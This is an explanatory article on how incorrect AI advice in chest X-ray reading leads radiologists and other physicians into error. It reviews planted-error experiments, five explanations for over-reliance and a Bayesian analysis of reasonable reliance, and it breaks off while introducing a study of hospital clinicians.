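# Wrong AI advice in chest X-ray reading: how far it misleads radiologists and other physicians

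## What a physician sees when AI advises on a chest X-ray

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat picture of the inside of the chest. X-rays pass through the body and strike a detector on the far side. Bone and the heart absorb much of the beam and appear white, while the air in the lungs lets it through and appears dark. Physicians order chest X-rays more often than any other kind of X-ray, and use them to look for pneumonia, lung cancer, fluid around the lungs and many other conditions.

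Over the past decade, companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses chest X-rays and gives the physician a reading. Most of these readings are correct, but when one is wrong, the physician often makes the same mistake. Since about 2021, researchers have run experiments to find out how often this happens and to which physicians.

### Why the image hides disease

A chest X-ray shows everything between the X-ray tube and the detector in one flat image, so structures overlap. A nodule (a small round spot that may be an early cancer) behind the heart adds a little white to an area that is already white. *Digital Tomosynthesis as a Problem-Solving Technique to Confirm or Exclude Pulmonary Lesions* (Baratella, Quaia and colleagues, 2023) lists four "hidden areas" of the chest: the tops of the lungs, the region behind the heart, the zone next to the diaphragm, and the hila,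 where the large vessels and airways enter the lungs. The ribs, collarbone and shoulder blade all overlap the tops of the lungs.

Overlapping structures can also look like disease. Baratella and colleagues studied 353 patients with a suspicious shadow in one of the hidden areas, and in 92 the shadow came from a dense patch of bone or from vessels and bones crossing each other.

Chest X-rays find only 70–80% of lung cancers in screening, according to *Lung cancer screening by single-shot dual-energy subtraction using flat-panel detector* (2021), mostly because ribs and collarbones lie over the lungs. Size also affects whether an abnormality is visible. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,707 chest X-rays with CT scans, which avoid the overlap by imaging the chest in thin slices. The CT scans confirmed 3,573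 abnormalities, and radiologists could not make out 44.6% of them on the X-ray. That figure needs some care because the researchers automatically counted every nodule under 6 mm as invisible. These small nodules made up 433 of the 588 classed as invisible. Another 57 were in hard-to-see places such as the lung tips or behind the heart, and bone, diaphragm or neighbouring disease covered 21 more.

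Annemiek Snoeckx, a radiologist in Antwerp, told a European congress in March 2026 that the chest X-ray is among the hardest examinations to interpret well, although people consider it basic (AuntMinnieEurope, *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*).

### Who reads it, and when

The radiologist, a physician who specialises in medical images, writes the formal report. In English hospitals with AI support, the average wait for this report has fallen from five days to four, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). A patient who is short of breath at midnight needs a decision sooner, so the emergency or internal medicine physician on duty reads the image and acts on it.

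At one American hospital, emergency physicians interpreted X-rays themselves from early evening until about 6:30 in the morning, and a radiologist gave the final reading the next day (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019, *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*). Between 2012 and 2015 they read 16,111 images this way, 45% of them chest X-rays, and the radiologist agreed with 93.5% of their readings. Only two of the 1,044 disagreements put a patient at serious risk. Both were cases of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The hospital had to call one of those patients back from home.

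Tranovich and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower agreement at other hospitals, with emergency physicians and radiologists agreeing on as few as 52% of suspected pneumonias. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the radiologist can be wrong too. In some places, no second reading follows at all. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (2026) describes outlying emergency departments where general practitioners cover urgent shifts and every radiologist works at a distant central hospital.

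AI advice reaches both radiologists, who have spent years reading chest X-rays, and other physicians, who have less training in reading them, often less time, and sometimes nobody to ask.

### The forms the advice takes

A hypothetical 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department at nine in the evening with a cough that has lasted a month. His X-ray shows a faint round shadow at the top of the right lung, where the first rib passes under the collarbone. Depending on the product, the physician's screen might show one or more of the following.

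| Form of output | What appears for this patient |
|---|---|
| Normal/abnormal flag | The word "Abnormal" in a corner of the image |
| Named diagnosis | "Right upper lobe nodule, suspicious for lung cancer" |
| Confidence figure | "83%" beside the diagnosis |
| Box | A rectangle around the shadow |
| Heat map, or saliency map | A colour overlay, brightest over the shadow, marking the regions that weighed most in the output |
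| Prototype explanation | Another patient's X-ray with a typical nodule, next to this one |
| Written explanation | "Rounded opacity of about 12 mm at the right lung tip, partly behind the collarbone" |
| Drafted report | Full report text with the nodule in it and a recommendation for CT, ready to edit and sign |

These forms leave the physician with different amounts of work. If the AI only flags the image as abnormal, the physician still has to search all of it for the abnormality. If the AI draws a box, the physician no longer has to search and only has to judge whether the finding inside it is real. A drafted report also supplies the conclusion, written in the terms physicians use.

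Experiments have used several of these forms. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, put "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the top right corner of each image and, in one condition, added a box. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave a diagnosis and the image findings behind it. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared boxes with prototype images. According to the Radiological Society of North America's news item *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, their advice carried either high confidence (80–94%) or low confidence (65–79%). At low confidence, the boxes were less precise and the prototype images less typical.

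Software in use commonly gives a probability for each disease and sometimes marks its location, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* (2025). Systems that draft report text are newer. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) describes a system that wrote structured reports for radiologists in the care of 296 patients and cut their reading time by 18.3%. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), the software suggested report fragments while three radiologists wrote, and they could accept, change or reject each fragment.

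AI now supports one in three chest X-rays in England, Civil Service World reports, and a clinician still reviews every image the software flags. The government plans to extend these tools from half of England's NHS trusts (which run its public hospitals) to all of them by 2029, according to its announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). Across all types of imaging in the UK, 75% of radiology departments use AI, 58% use it to pick out features on scans, and only 11% use it to draft reports, according to a census described in the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* (2026).

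### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the man with the cough has a CT scan the next day, and it shows that his lung is clear and the shadow was only the rib crossing the collarbone. Every row of the table was then a false positive, meaning that it reported a disease that was absent. A false negative is the opposite error, in which the reading misses a disease that is present, as when the software labels an image "Normal" although there is a cancer behind the heart. The false positive gives this patient a needless scan and a night of worry, while a false negative can delay treatment by months.

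Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a reader, human or machine, correctly calls ill. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. Typical values for chest X-ray software are a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89, according to a review of 503 studies that Bernstein and colleagues cite. Such software misses the disease in 13 of every 100 patients who have it and raises a false alarm for 11 of every 100 who don't.

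Those numbers sound reassuring, but most people who have a chest X-ray do not have the disease in question. If 20 patients in 1,000 have lung cancer, the same software flags about 17 of them and also about 108 of the 980 who are healthy, so roughly six flags in seven are false. Something like this turned up in the comparison by Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, where only 4% of one commercial tool's pneumothorax alarms were correct. (Their sample contained just 20 visible cases, so the exact figure is shaky.)

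The maker of an AI tool can usually raise its sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, or the reverse. For nodules that were visible on the X-ray, one tool in that comparison had a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 90.3%, and the other had 46.3% and 95.3%. The second tool raised about half as many false alarms but missed more than half of the patients with visible nodules. Adding a human reader does not by itself remove the trade-off. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) pooled the separate findings of an AI system and one emergency physician on 920 patients, and sensitivity rose while specificity fell.

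That kind of pooling treats the two readers as independent, but in practice the physician sees the advice and may change their mind because of it. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and when the adviser is a machine, the usual term is automation bias.

### How researchers plant errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong, and they need to know what physicians would have answered without it. A working AI system is poorly suited to this because researchers can't choose which cases it gets wrong. It may well fail on the same difficult images that physicians misread on their own, so a shared mistake wouldn't prove that the advice influenced them. In many experiments, researchers therefore write the advice themselves, make a known share of it wrong, present it as the output of an AI system and compare the physicians' answers.

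Gaube and colleagues took eight cases from an open database of hospital X-rays, choosing some to test known blind spots, including disease behind the heart and at the lung tips. They prepared correct and incorrect advice with the help of a panel of radiologists, and supported the incorrect diagnoses with plausible findings. Each physician received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two, chosen at random. The researchers made most of the advice correct because they expected any system in real use to be right more often than not. Some physicians read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", and others that it came from a radiologist named Dr. S. Johnson. The study described both as having a record "on par with experts in the field".

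The cases with incorrect advice were chosen at random for each physician, so the same X-ray came with correct advice for one physician and incorrect advice for another. Since the image was the same, a difference between their answers reflects the advice. The physicians could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a modification, or reject it and offer their own. On the two cases with incorrect advice, any rejection counted as correct, even if the replacement diagnosis was also wrong, so the scoring if anything overstates the accuracy of physicians who received bad advice.

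This design doesn't include a reading of the same image without advice, so it measures the difference between good and bad advice, and part of that difference is the help that good advice gives. Bernstein and colleagues could separate that help from the harm of bad advice because their radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, the first time without AI. CT scans had confirmed that 45 of the patients were healthy, and biopsies had confirmed cancer in the other 45. The sham AI missed 4 of the cancers and flagged 8 of the healthy patients, giving it a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%, not far from those of real products.

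These experiments depend on deception, because a physician who knows that someone has planted errors will look for them, and the experiment will then measure that search. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that the study would try out several AI programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every result. They explained the deception afterwards. One of the six radiologists did not fully believe the story and guessed that the experimenter might be studying the radiologist's own behaviour, so the researchers excluded that person's answers. Because researchers control the advice, they can also change one thing at a time, such as by putting the same words under two labels or showing the same flag with and without a box.

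One limitation of the method is that the physicians know they are in a study and that no patient will suffer for a wrong answer. This could make them more careless than at work, or more careful if they suspect a test. Gaube and colleagues told their participants to expect the whole set to take 10 to 15 minutes. Another limitation is that the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in a quarter of the cases in one experiment and in 12 of 90 in the other.

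Results appear either in percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages, or as relative changes. A fall from 80% correct to 50% correct is 30 percentage points, or 37.5% in relative terms.

The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so 80 correct and 20 wrong gives odds of 4, and 50 of each gives odds of 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. In this example it is 4, although the physicians in the better condition gave only 1.6 times as many correct answers.

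## Five explanations of why physicians follow wrong advice

Physicians who could have read an X-ray correctly may still follow wrong advice. Researchers have offered at least five explanations, which point to different remedies. If physicians stick with whatever they see first, hospitals should show the advice later. If physicians fear contradicting the software in writing, the remedy concerns which results hospitals keep on file. More than one cause could contribute to the same misreading.

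### Anchoring on the suggested diagnosis

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little from it. Gaube and colleagues propose that a suggested diagnosis anchors physicians and then triggers "confirmatory hypothesis testing", in which physicians pay attention to the features that fit the suggestion.

Suppose the man with the month-old cough does have cancer, and the advice reads "right upper lobe pneumonia". A physician who starts from that diagnosis looks for haziness around the shadow and will probably find some in a faint shadow under the collarbone. If the physician starts from the image alone, they have to work out what the shadow is and consider pneumonia as only one possibility.

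This account depends largely on when the advice arrives. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. But software can show them its reading before they have looked, and they may then search for signs that confirm it instead of doing their own reading. Gaube and colleagues suggest giving AI advice only on request, because earlier work found that people who can choose whether to take advice often give it less weight than their own judgement.

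If anchoring is the cause, wrong advice from a colleague misleads physicians about as much as wrong advice from an AI. Training should help somewhat, because a radiologist has more knowledge for judging the suggestion, but the radiologist still starts from it.

Anchoring better explains why physicians follow wrong advice that names a disease than why they follow a wrong "Normal", which gives them no feature to look for. With "Normal", anchoring would have to work by cutting the search short, so that the physician glances at the usual places, sees nothing alarming and stops.

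### Deference to an authority, especially on the record

Bernstein and colleagues connect their work to the "appeal to authority", a term from logic for accepting a claim because of who makes it. They presume that the more accurate radiologists believe a system to be, the more its mistakes will sway them. Their participants had reason to believe the software was accurate, because the experimenter told them that every program scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

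Radiologists may defer sincerely, because they conclude that the software's reading is probably better than their own. They may also defer defensively, still believing their own reading but going along with the software because a disagreement could look bad later. To test for the defensive motive, Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another session that they would not. They hypothesized that wrong advice would cause more errors when it stayed on file, because agreeing with it would then be safer if a case reached court.

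Radiologists may follow wrong advice because they fear the legal consequences of overruling it. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the file shows that the software found the cancer and the radiologist overruled it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein warns that this could be worse for the radiologist than missing the cancer with no AI involved. His co-author Grayson Baird argues in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that radiologists have too much to lose by contradicting the software, since lawyers can hold a mistaken disagreement against them. In the team's research with mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist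 had agreed with the AI. Telling jurors how often the AI errs also reduced the blame.

The mock-juror results show that the incentive exists, but they don't show whether radiologists act on it. The defensive motive should also be weaker in an experiment than in a hospital, because nobody can sue over an answer given in an experiment. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

An explanation based on authority also depends on how much authority physicians grant a machine, and there are two opposing ideas about that. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, coined that term for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. They attribute the reluctance to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe the opposite, a preference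 for algorithmic over human judgement.

The two ideas conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note that the aversion paper concerns what people do after seeing an algorithm fail, although other researchers have cited it as if it covered the use of algorithms in general. A physician could trust new software at first and stop trusting it after one obvious mistake. An experiment that never reveals which advice was wrong is unlikely to produce much of this kind of aversion, unless the physicians catch the errors themselves. It is still unsettled whether the source of advice matters at all, according to the literature review in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

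### Acceptance without checking

Some displays may make advice so easy to understand that physicians don't check it. The researchers who compared boxes with prototype images call this "simple trust", or "reliance without verification". They measure it by how quickly physicians align their final diagnosis with the advice.

A box directs the physician's eye to one spot, and because structures in the chest overlap, there is usually some shadow inside it. A prototype image takes more work to use, because the physician has to compare two patients' X-rays and decide whether they resemble each other, which leaves more time for doubt. On this view, directing attention to one spot is helpful when the AI is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

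Speed is an imperfect measure of trust, though. A physician who recognises a collapsed lung at a glance also agrees quickly, and has checked.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, extend the idea to written explanations. They suggest that people may rely too much on text because it is assertive and resembles human speech. Their software learned to write from sentences in radiologists' reports, so its explanations express certainty and doubt the way radiologists do. A reader may take that tone as a sign of competence, regardless of what the image shows.

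Kayser and colleagues also separate the correctness of an explanation from the correctness of the diagnosis. The sentence "There is an opacity at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia" may correctly locate an opacity when the patient has a partly collapsed lung instead of pneumonia. They call such an explanation misleading, because its accurate details support a wrong diagnosis. If the sentence described an opacity where the physician could see only clear lung, it would be revealing, because the error would alert the physician to the wrong diagnosis. Whether an explanation protects the physician therefore depends partly on whether it is wrong when the diagnosis is wrong.

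Bernstein and colleagues expected boxes to have the opposite effect and reduce both kinds of error. They reason that a box spares radiologists a search on images the AI classifies as abnormal, so they have more attention left for images it classifies as normal. This argument applies to false negatives, where the software draws no box. The concern that radiologists accept boxes without checking them applies mainly to false positives, where the box surrounds healthy tissue, so the same product could have both effects.

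### Differences between individual readers

Each of these explanations describes a typical physician, but physicians may vary too much for one to exist. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, argue that AI assistance helps some radiologists and harms others, and that a hospital cannot use the obvious characteristics to predict whom it will help. They considered years of experience, a subspecialty in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools, and skill when reading alone. They suggest looking instead at cognitive abilities, adaptability to new technology and ways of making decisions.

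Yu and colleagues base part of their case on a statistical argument about why weaker readers can seem to gain more from AI than they do. Suppose a radiologist misreads an image through bad luck without AI, then reads it correctly with AI some weeks later. The radiologist looks like a weak reader who benefited from the AI, but the AI may have made no difference. Similarly, a radiologist who reads an image correctly by luck without AI can look like a strong reader whom the AI made worse. Yu and colleagues avoid both errors by measuring a radiologist's skill on one set of images and the effect of the AI on another.

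In practice, a hospital would therefore have to test each radiologist with the software before deciding who should use it. This explanation is incomplete, however, because it describes how the harm is spread among readers but not what happens in any one reader's mind. Some readers might anchor strongly while others defer to authority, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a cognitive mechanism from their findings. The study's measure also combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so a radiologist with an average near zero could be ignoring the AI or always following it.

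### Reasonable reliance on a usually correct adviser

The remaining explanation is that following wrong advice is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. A physician can't know in advance which advice is wrong. If the adviser is right most of the time, it is sensible to give its opinion real weight, even though doing so will sometimes lead to a wrong reading.

Bayes' rule gives the right weight. It takes the odds of cancer before the advice and multiplies them by a ratio that measures the strength of the advice:

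odds after = odds before × (chance of this advice if cancer is present ÷ chance of this advice if cancer is absent)

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a patient has cancer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the AI returns "normal". At the typical sensitivity of 0.87 and specificity of 0.89, the AI returns "normal" for 13% of patients with cancer and 89% of those without, a ratio of about 0.15. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.58, so the reader should now put the probability of cancer at about 37%.

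This is sensible because it corrects more errors than it causes. If a reader is correctly 80% sure of cancer in each of 100 patients, 80 have cancer and 20 do not. The AI returns "normal" for about 10 of the 80 and about 18 of the 20. A reader who yields to it every time therefore corrects about 18 false alarms and misses about 10 cancers. An experiment that scores only the images with wrong advice counts the missed cancers but leaves out the corrected false alarms.

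Greater confidence protects the reader. At 95% sure, the same advice brings the probability down only to about 74%.

A physician also has to decide what to do, and one error can do more harm than the other. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) uses a model in which a radiologist should recommend follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering a needless CT scan, follow-up is right at any probability above about 9%. At 37%, the patient should still have the scan. Reasonable reliance on the AI can therefore justify a loss of confidence here, but not sending the patient home.

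Following a false alarm is easier to defend. A reader who is 20% sure of cancer and sees "abnormal" should multiply odds of 0.25 by 0.87/0.11, which raises the probability to about 66%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The sensitivity and specificity in the example come from Aggarwal, Sounderajah and colleagues (2021), *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, whose search for studies ended in January 2020, so newer software may do better. A larger problem is that these figures average over easy and hard images, and a reader who is only 80% sure is probably looking at a hard one. If the same images are hard for the AI, its sensitivity and specificity on them might both be, say, 0.60. The ratio would then be 0.40/0.60, and the reader should still be 73% sure of cancer, rather than the 37% calculated from the published averages.

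A related problem arises when the AI relies on evidence the reader has already counted. Bayes' rule, as Agarwal and colleagues write it, uses the probability of the advice given what the reader has already seen. In the version of the example where the shadow on the coughing man's X-ray is only a rib crossing the collarbone, the physician sees the shadow and is 80% sure of cancer, and the software returns "abnormal". Treating the two opinions as independent would raise the probability to 97%. But if the software responded only to the same shadow, it has added no evidence, and the physician should stay at 80%.

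Physicians can also count the advice twice. Suppose a physician sees the advice "normal" before studying the image and unknowingly lets it lower their estimate from 80% to 37%. If they then treat 37% as their own independent opinion and apply the advice again, they end at about 8%. Anchoring could in this way make reasonable reliance on the advice unreasonable.

Correlation neglect is economists' term for failing to allow for shared evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI can worsen the decisions of people who make this error, while people who combine the evidence correctly do at least as well on average when they have more of it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds the reader's trust in the AI as a separate quantity. In its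 model, a reader who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully can become less accurate as the AI improves if the reader already has more than half of the AI's evidence, though distrust can partly compensate.

Double counting alone, however, causes only a small average loss. Kong and colleagues' formula gives a loss of at most about 1.4 percentage points for a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided and fully trusts the AI. The serious harm would occur on images where the shared evidence is misleading.

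Readers can also give the AI's evidence the wrong weight. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" only for giving it more weight than one's own evidence, and call the reverse "automation neglect". In the example, a reader who gives the word "normal" half its proper weight (on the logarithmic scale their model uses) ends up 60% sure of cancer, and one who gives it one and a half times that weight ends up 18% sure. Their usage is narrower than the ordinary one, since even a reader who weighs all the evidence correctly will sometimes follow wrong advice.

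### What each explanation predicts

The researchers stated only some of the predictions below, and the others are inferences from the mechanism they propose. Anchoring and reasonable reliance predict the same effect of the AI label, provided both advisers have the same track record. Changing the stated error rate would better distinguish the two explanations, because a reasonable reader relies less on an adviser who is wrong more often, whereas an anchored reader starts from the suggestion whatever the error rate.

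| Explanation | Specialty | AI label | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Wrong advice misleads both groups, radiologists perhaps somewhat less | No effect | Any named diagnosis misleads, with or without a box or text |
| Deference to authority | Physicians with less training defer more, but fear of the record affects radiologists too | Matters, in a direction that depends on whether physicians rank the machine above or below a colleague | Matters less than whether the result stays on file |
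| Acceptance without checking | Physicians who find checking harder accept more | Little effect if the display is the same | Boxes and fluent text increase the harm of wrong advice |
| Individual differences | A poor guide to who goes wrong | Varies from reader to reader | No single display suits everyone |
| Reasonable reliance | Radiologists follow less, if their greater confidence is justified | No effect if the stated accuracy is the same | Matters only if it helps the reader judge whether the advice is right |

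## How much error rises over unaided reading

All five explanations depend on the assumption that wrong advice causes physicians to misread X-rays they would otherwise read correctly. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know how accurately physicians read without advice, and some of the chest X-ray experiments did not measure that.

### The need for an unaided baseline

An experiment that compares only correct advice with wrong advice can't show how much wrong advice raises error over unaided reading. For example, two groups of physicians might each read 90 of 100 X-rays correctly with correct advice and 50 with wrong advice, so the experiment would find the same gap of 40 percentage points in both. If the first group gets 88 right with no advice, wrong advice lowers its score by 38 and correct advice raises it by only 2. If the second group gets 52 right with no advice,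 wrong advice lowers its score by only 2 and correct advice raises it by 38. The first group's hospital should worry about the software's mistakes, while the second group's hospital has physicians who read X-rays poorly without help.

The experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues that compared boxes with prototype images does not establish how much wrong advice raises error over unaided reading. According to RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, physicians were right in 85% to 93% of cases when the advice was correct, depending on the display, and in 24% to 26% when it was incorrect. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 45 percentage points if they would have been right 70% of the time unaided, but by only about 15 if they would have been right 40% of the time.

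Bernstein and his co-author Grayson Baird raised the same objection to a German and Dutch mammography study, in which radiologists erred more often on images where the AI erred. The study "can't show causation, because they forgot to have them read it without AI", Baird said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*. This objection is a little too strong for some experiments. Gaube and colleagues assigned wrong advice at random, so their comparison shows that the advice changed physicians' answers, though not how much of the change was for the worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats trials that lack the necessary comparison only as a source of hypotheses.

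Comparing with a baseline also shows how often physicians would have made the same mistake without the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study outside radiology, the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and physicians gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). In another 47 consultations the AI was wrong but physicians never saw its suggestion, and they still matched it in 19 (40%). The rate was about 17 points higher when physicians saw the suggestion, and with so few consultations even that difference could be due to chance. The 57% figure alone would therefore overstate how often the AI misled physicians.

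### Radiologists with and without planted errors

Bernstein and colleagues measured unaided reading, and their experiment gives the most direct estimate of how much wrong AI advice raises error in reading chest X-rays. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience took part, but the researchers excluded the one who doubted the cover story from the analysis. In each of four sessions, the radiologists read all 90 X-rays, said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A "no" for a patient with cancer counted as a false negative, and a "yes" for a healthy patient as a false positive.

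The setting was partly realistic. The radiologists sat in a clinical reading room with their usual kind of monitor, while the experimenter followed by video call and read each AI result aloud. But the radiologists saw only the frontal view, not the side view a hospital might also have, and they had no patient history. The researchers told them that all the patients were outpatients aged 55 to 75 who smoked. To encourage effort, the researchers also falsely said they would compare the radiologists' performance afterwards.

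The sham AI gave the same results in all three later sessions, including the same 12 errors. The table shows the radiologists' error rates on those 12 X-rays in the unaided session and in the session where they saw no boxes and believed the AI's results would stay on file. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate roughly how far the true rate could be from the estimate.

| Planted error | Readings | Wrong answers, unaided | Wrong answers, with wrong advice | Approximate change in readings |
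|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" on 4 X-rays with cancer | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2.7% (0.4–16.0%) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9%) | From 0 or 1 wrong to 6 or 7 |
| "Abnormal" on 8 X-rays without cancer | 5 × 8 = 40 | 51.4% (19.4–82.3%) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8%) | From about 21 wrong to about 34 |

In one of the other two AI sessions, the researchers said they would delete the results, and in the other they added a box. Error rates in both were somewhat lower but still far above the unaided rates.

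The percentages are apparently estimates from the researchers' statistical model rather than raw counts. One wrong answer in 20 is 5%, so no count out of 20 could give 2.7%. The last column only restates these estimates in another form.

False negatives rose by 30 percentage points and false positives by 35, which made false negatives 12 times as common and false positives 1.7 times as common. The twelvefold increase deserves little weight because the unaided false-negative rate amounts to only about half a reading. If the true unaided rate were 16%, the top of its interval, wrong AI advice would only have doubled it.

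A third measure of the harm is the share of correct unaided readings that wrong advice turned into errors. Unaided, the radiologists were right on nearly all of the 20 cancer readings, and wrong advice reversed about 31% of those correct readings. They were right on only about 19 of the 40 readings of healthy patients, and wrong advice reversed about 71% of those. These percentages assume that wrong advice never turned a wrong answer into a right one. By this measure, false alarms were much more likely to mislead the radiologists than missed cancers were.

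### What so few readings can support

Five people reading four X-rays produce 20 readings, but these carry less information than readings of 20 different X-rays. If one of the four cancers was unusually faint, that would probably have led several radiologists to abandon the diagnosis. The experiment gives good reason to think wrong advice misleads radiologists often enough to matter, but it can't show whether the true rise in missed cancers is nearer 15 percentage points or 45.

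The researchers calculated that if the advice had no effect, a difference in false positives this large would arise by chance about once in 100 experiments. The corresponding figure for false negatives is about 6 in 1,000. The intervals for false positives overlap, but the same radiologists read the same X-rays both times, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate intervals imply.

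The unaided session always came first, so anything that changed over the 16 months of the study could have affected the comparison. A greater readiness to order CT scans would not explain the results, because it would have led to more false alarms but fewer missed cancers, and both errors increased. The radiologists are also unlikely to have remembered many of the images, because the sessions were on average almost four months apart. Boredom is harder to rule out, since a radiologist who is tired of the same 90 X-rays might rely on the advice more than one who is seeing them for the first time.

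The readers were also unusual because all six radiologists co-authored the paper. They didn't learn the experiment's purpose until it was over, so knowing it couldn't have biased their readings. But the researchers recruited them for convenience from among their colleagues at one institution, and radiologists elsewhere might be more or less willing to contradict a result that the experimenter has just read aloud.

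The radiologists already wanted a CT scan in 51.4% of readings of the eight healthy patients before any AI had called them abnormal. This may be partly because they believed the patients were older smokers, they had only one view of the chest, and a needless scan had no consequences. The rise to 86.0% with a false alarm from the AI therefore shows the effect on radiologists who are already unsure. It doesn't measure how often a false alarm would sway them on an X-ray that looks plainly normal.

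Bernstein and colleagues argue that the harm in hospitals is probably larger than in their experiment, because they planted errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly. Bernstein made a similar point in The Brown Daily Herald, saying that in practice AI will contradict radiologists on more ambiguous cases, where they are easier to mislead. The description of the X-rays as easy to read correctly fits the four cancers but hardly fits the eight healthy patients. The results do lend the argument some support, because wrong advice turned a larger share of correct readings into errors on the doubtful images. But a radiologist at work often has a side view, earlier X-rays and the patient's history to check the software against, as well as a patient who will suffer from a mistake, so it is still uncertain whether the harm is larger in hospitals.

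### Whether reasonable reliance could produce the rise

The missed cancers do not prove that the radiologists weighed the advice badly. They had wanted a CT scan for nearly every one of these patients, and they changed their minds a third of the time when the advice was "Normal". But their high rate of false alarms suggests that they asked for scans on modest suspicion, not because they were sure of cancer.

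A radiologist might be 40% sure of cancer and, as in the earlier example, order a scan at any probability above about 9%. The sham AI returned "Normal" for 4 of the 45 patients with cancer and 37 of the 45 without, a ratio of about 0.11. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by this ratio lowers the probability of cancer to about 7%, so the radiologist would not order the scan and, if the patient had cancer, would miss it despite reasoning correctly. A radiologist who started at 80% would end at about 30% and should still order the scan.

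The rise in missed cancers is therefore consistent with reasonable reliance on the AI if the radiologists' initial suspicion was modest, but suggests one of the other explanations if their suspicion was strong. Their confidence ratings barely changed between sessions, so they don't help decide between these explanations.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of them with lung cancer, software of typical accuracy misses two or three cancers and wrongly flags about 108 healthy people. If wrong advice raised physicians' error rates by the same 30 points for missed cancers and 35 points for false alarms, it would cause fewer than one additional missed cancer and about 37 additional needless CT scans. Even if one missed cancer is as bad as ten needless scans, the additional scans would do more harm in total. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the benefit of correct advice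 and assumes that physicians at work are as undecided about healthy patients as those in the experiment were.

In a mammography study, readers also missed more cancers when the AI was wrong, but they raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, in which ten readers used a commercial tool. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool on cancers it had missed, while their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

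Few chest X-ray experiments so far have both planted errors in AI advice and measured how physicians read without it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) collected 4,620 pairs of answers from 231 physicians, who each read 20 X-rays before and after seeing the output of an AI tool in clinical use. Despite its size, the study doesn't fill this gap, because it was an online survey with a fixed set of images, and a set of 20 can include only a few AI errors, however many physicians read it.

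### Hospital clinicians and biased AI

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) reports the largest experiment with an unaided baseline for physicians outside radiology. It concerns hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The 457 participants were hospitalists (physicians who specialise in inpatient care), nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states.

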